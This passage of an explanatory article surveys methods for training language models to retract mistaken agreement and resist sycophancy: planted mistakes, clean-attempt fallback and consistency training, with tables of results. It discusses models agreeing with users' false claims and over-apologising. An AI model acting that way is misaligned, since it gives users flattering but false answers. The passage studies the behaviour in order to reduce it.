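These models are old, and developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train thinking models, which often revise mistakes in their reasoning. SCoRe trained a single round of correction in which the model was prompted to look for an error, whereas the mountain cook gives no such hint.

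Nam and colleagues mention two recent methods. Liu et al. (2025, a different group from the one behind *TRUTH DECAY*) train a model on several attempts in which the only feedback is a message such as "Try again". Klissarov et al. (2026) have a model learn from conversations with a teacher that has information the model lacks.

On-policy distillation also uses a teacher, but the teacher labels every token. The student writes a reply, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in that reply, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is close to DAgger, with a stronger model as the expert. The drawback for agreement errors is that the teacher normally receives the same history, so the student's earlier agreement could skew the teacher's probabilities too. A developer could avoid this by giving the teacher the correct boiling point or a history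 without the agreement.

### Rewarding right answers after planted mistakes

A developer can also put mistakes in the history and reward the model for answering correctly anyway. Nam and colleagues trained three small models this way on a set of school science questions and a set of questions about what people think and feel. They then tested the models on these sets and on harder or broader ones. In some tests, the history contained three wrong replies under the assistant's name. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer, so the study also tested sycophancy.

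They report that after training with planted mistakes, accuracy was on average 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the wrong answers were the assistant's, and 60% higher when the user suggested them. These gains are relative and vary widely. The table gives average accuracy after each kind of training.

| Model | Questions | Three wrong assistant replies | Wrong suggestion from the user |
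|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Science and knowledge | 58.6% → 58.4% | 62.7% → 61.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Social | 47.3% → 65.2% | 40.4% → 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science and knowledge | 39.5% → 42.8% | 12.7% → 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Social | 46.3% → 62.7% | 27.7% → 58.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Science and knowledge | 28.8% → 46.4% | 29.9% → 44.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Social | 24.8% → 62.8% | 22.3% → 42.5% |

The training barely improved Qwen3-4B's performance on science and knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, three planted mistakes had cut its accuracy from 40.9% to 17.2%, and after the training it scored 17.7%. The school science questions used in training were probably too easy for it. It answered 95% of them correctly despite the planted mistakes, so there were few failures to penalise. Training on mistakes that don't mislead a model apparently helps little, as with the artificial errors in arithmetic.

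Ordinary reinforcement learning made one model, Qwen2.5-3B, much less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. On school science questions with such a suggestion, it scored 71.6% before any training, 14.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 91.5% after training with planted mistakes. The other two models didn't show this drop, but the result shows that rewarding correct answers to neutral questions doesn't guarantee resistance to a user's mistake.

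The training helped much less when the models made fresh mistakes of their own. Over three attempts at GPQA Diamond questions, the two Qwen models scored about one point higher than after ordinary training, and Gemma scored eight points higher. On a set of social questions, the gains were between zero and two points. Nam and colleagues point out that learning to ignore a wrong answer doesn't teach a model to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

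This limit may matter less for agreement errors, because the model can already have the knowledge and only need to use it. A model often gives the correct boiling point when asked neutrally, and some models agreed with false claims while their reasoning still contained the truth. But the planted replies here were bare wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help a model take back an agreement it had explained at length.

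### Falling back to a clean attempt

Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer without showing the model how to reach it. Cheng and colleagues instead showed GPT-OSS-20B how to recover from a wrong draft. They built 80,000 examples from mathematics problems, half with a wrong draft and half with a right one. For a wrong draft, the target text began with a check in which the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. This was followed by a sentence saying that it needed to start again, then by reasoning that the model had written for the same problem without seeing any draft. For a right draft, the target was a check that had correctly judged the draft right, followed by the draft's answer.

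| Competition | No draft, before | Wrong draft, before → after | Right draft, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% |

The training recovered about two thirds of the loss on AIME 2024 but less than a quarter on the other three competitions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to the same problems did no better on any of them, with scores between 17.6% and 24.4% after a wrong draft.

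The last column is more worrying. After the training, the model scored roughly the same with a correct draft as it had with no draft, even though half the examples had taught it to reuse correct drafts. It may have become too ready to discard them. The fine-tuning might also have made it worse at mathematics in general, which would have lowered every score.

In the mountain hut conversation, falling back would mean checking the earlier agreement, rejecting it and working out the thermometer reading again. This would help only if the model also kept the altitude and everything else that was true in the history.

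### Training for the same answer with and without the user's opinion

Consistency training targets sycophancy directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) made a second version of each neutral question in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the model to give the second version the same answer it had given the neutral one.

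The method doesn't require labelled correct answers, because the target is the answer the model gives when nobody has expressed a view. It can therefore be used for agreement errors on matters of judgement as well as fact. Because the model generates the targets itself, they also match its current abilities. Training on answers from an older, weaker model worked less well.

A second version of the method trains the model so that its internal activations, over the words the two prompts share at the end, resemble those for the neutral prompt. The researchers had reason to expect this to work because when they overwrote all the activations of Gemma 2 2B with those from the neutral prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

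The researchers trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, and tested them on MMLU questions that weren't in the training data. Both versions of the training reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on the answers didn't lower accuracy on ordinary questions, and slightly raised it for the two largest Gemma models.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison on five models with 4 to 27 billion weights and added two more versions, one that matches the model's attention patterns and one that matches activity inside its layers. Both reduced sycophancy on held-out prompts substantially more than training on answers did.

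Those are single-turn results, with the opinion and the question in the same message. Gautam and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user rejects Gemma 3 27B's replies for up to 20 turns. Without consistency training, the model tends to write increasingly distressed replies. Training on answers reduced this distress to almost zero, but all three methods that match internal activity increased it. The test covered only one model and measured distress instead of agreement, but it shows that consistency training can work on a long history and that the best method for a single message may be the wrong one for a conversation.

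A developer could apply the same idea to earlier agreements. The model would answer the vitamin question after a neutral history, and then be trained to give that answer after a history in which it had agreed about the boiling water. The thermometer question is harder to handle this way. An answer written without the earlier agreement would give 90 °C with no reference to the model's previous answer, so the developer would have to add the retraction.

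Consistency training also requires someone to decide what the model should ignore. A cook's opinion about boiling water shouldn't change a thermometer's reading, but the altitude should. If the model's neutral answer is wrong or flattering, the training will make the model give that answer more consistently. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) showing that the method can reinforce problems a model already has.

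### The risk of taking back right answers

A model trained to retract its agreements may retract correct ones. The risk is greatest if every example shows a user objecting and the assistant apologising. That would teach the model to give in to objections, which is another form of sycophancy.

Whether retraction helps depends on how often the earlier agreements were wrong. Let w be the share that were wrong, c the share of wrong agreements that the model retracts, and a the share of right ones that it retracts. The net gain is

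wc − (1 − w)a.

Suppose 5% of a model's agreements are wrong, and it retracts 60% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 agreements, it would retract 30 wrong ones and about 48 correct ones. To avoid retracting more correct agreements than wrong ones, it would have to retract no more than about 3% of the correct ones.

SCoRe's results also show that the benefit of a second attempt depends on how often the first is wrong. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed 2.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. This was a clear gain because 40% of its first answers were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and the two rates had stayed the same, a second attempt would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

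Mixing right and wrong examples in equal numbers isn't enough to prevent over-correction. Cheng and colleagues did that, and their model still lost 22 to 28 points when the draft was already right. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs of right answers to their stored data, the model made the opposite error and never changed anything. Their reward for SCoRe, which penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one, reduced both kinds of error in mathematics.

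A test for agreement errors should therefore report c and a separately. The cook would say that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains in half the conversations, and at a lower one in the other half. Every conversation history would include the model's agreement. The cook would then sometimes ask "Are you sure?" and sometimes carry on. A model that apologises whenever someone asks would retract both claims equally often, but it would score very well if the test counted only the false claim.

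The test also has to check whether the model corrects its mistake after it apologises. On natural multiplication errors, the Qwen2.5 model that Wu and colleagues trained announced a mistake 78% of the time but corrected it only 40% of the time. A chat model might likewise apologise for its claim about boiling water and still give a thermometer reading of 110 °C.
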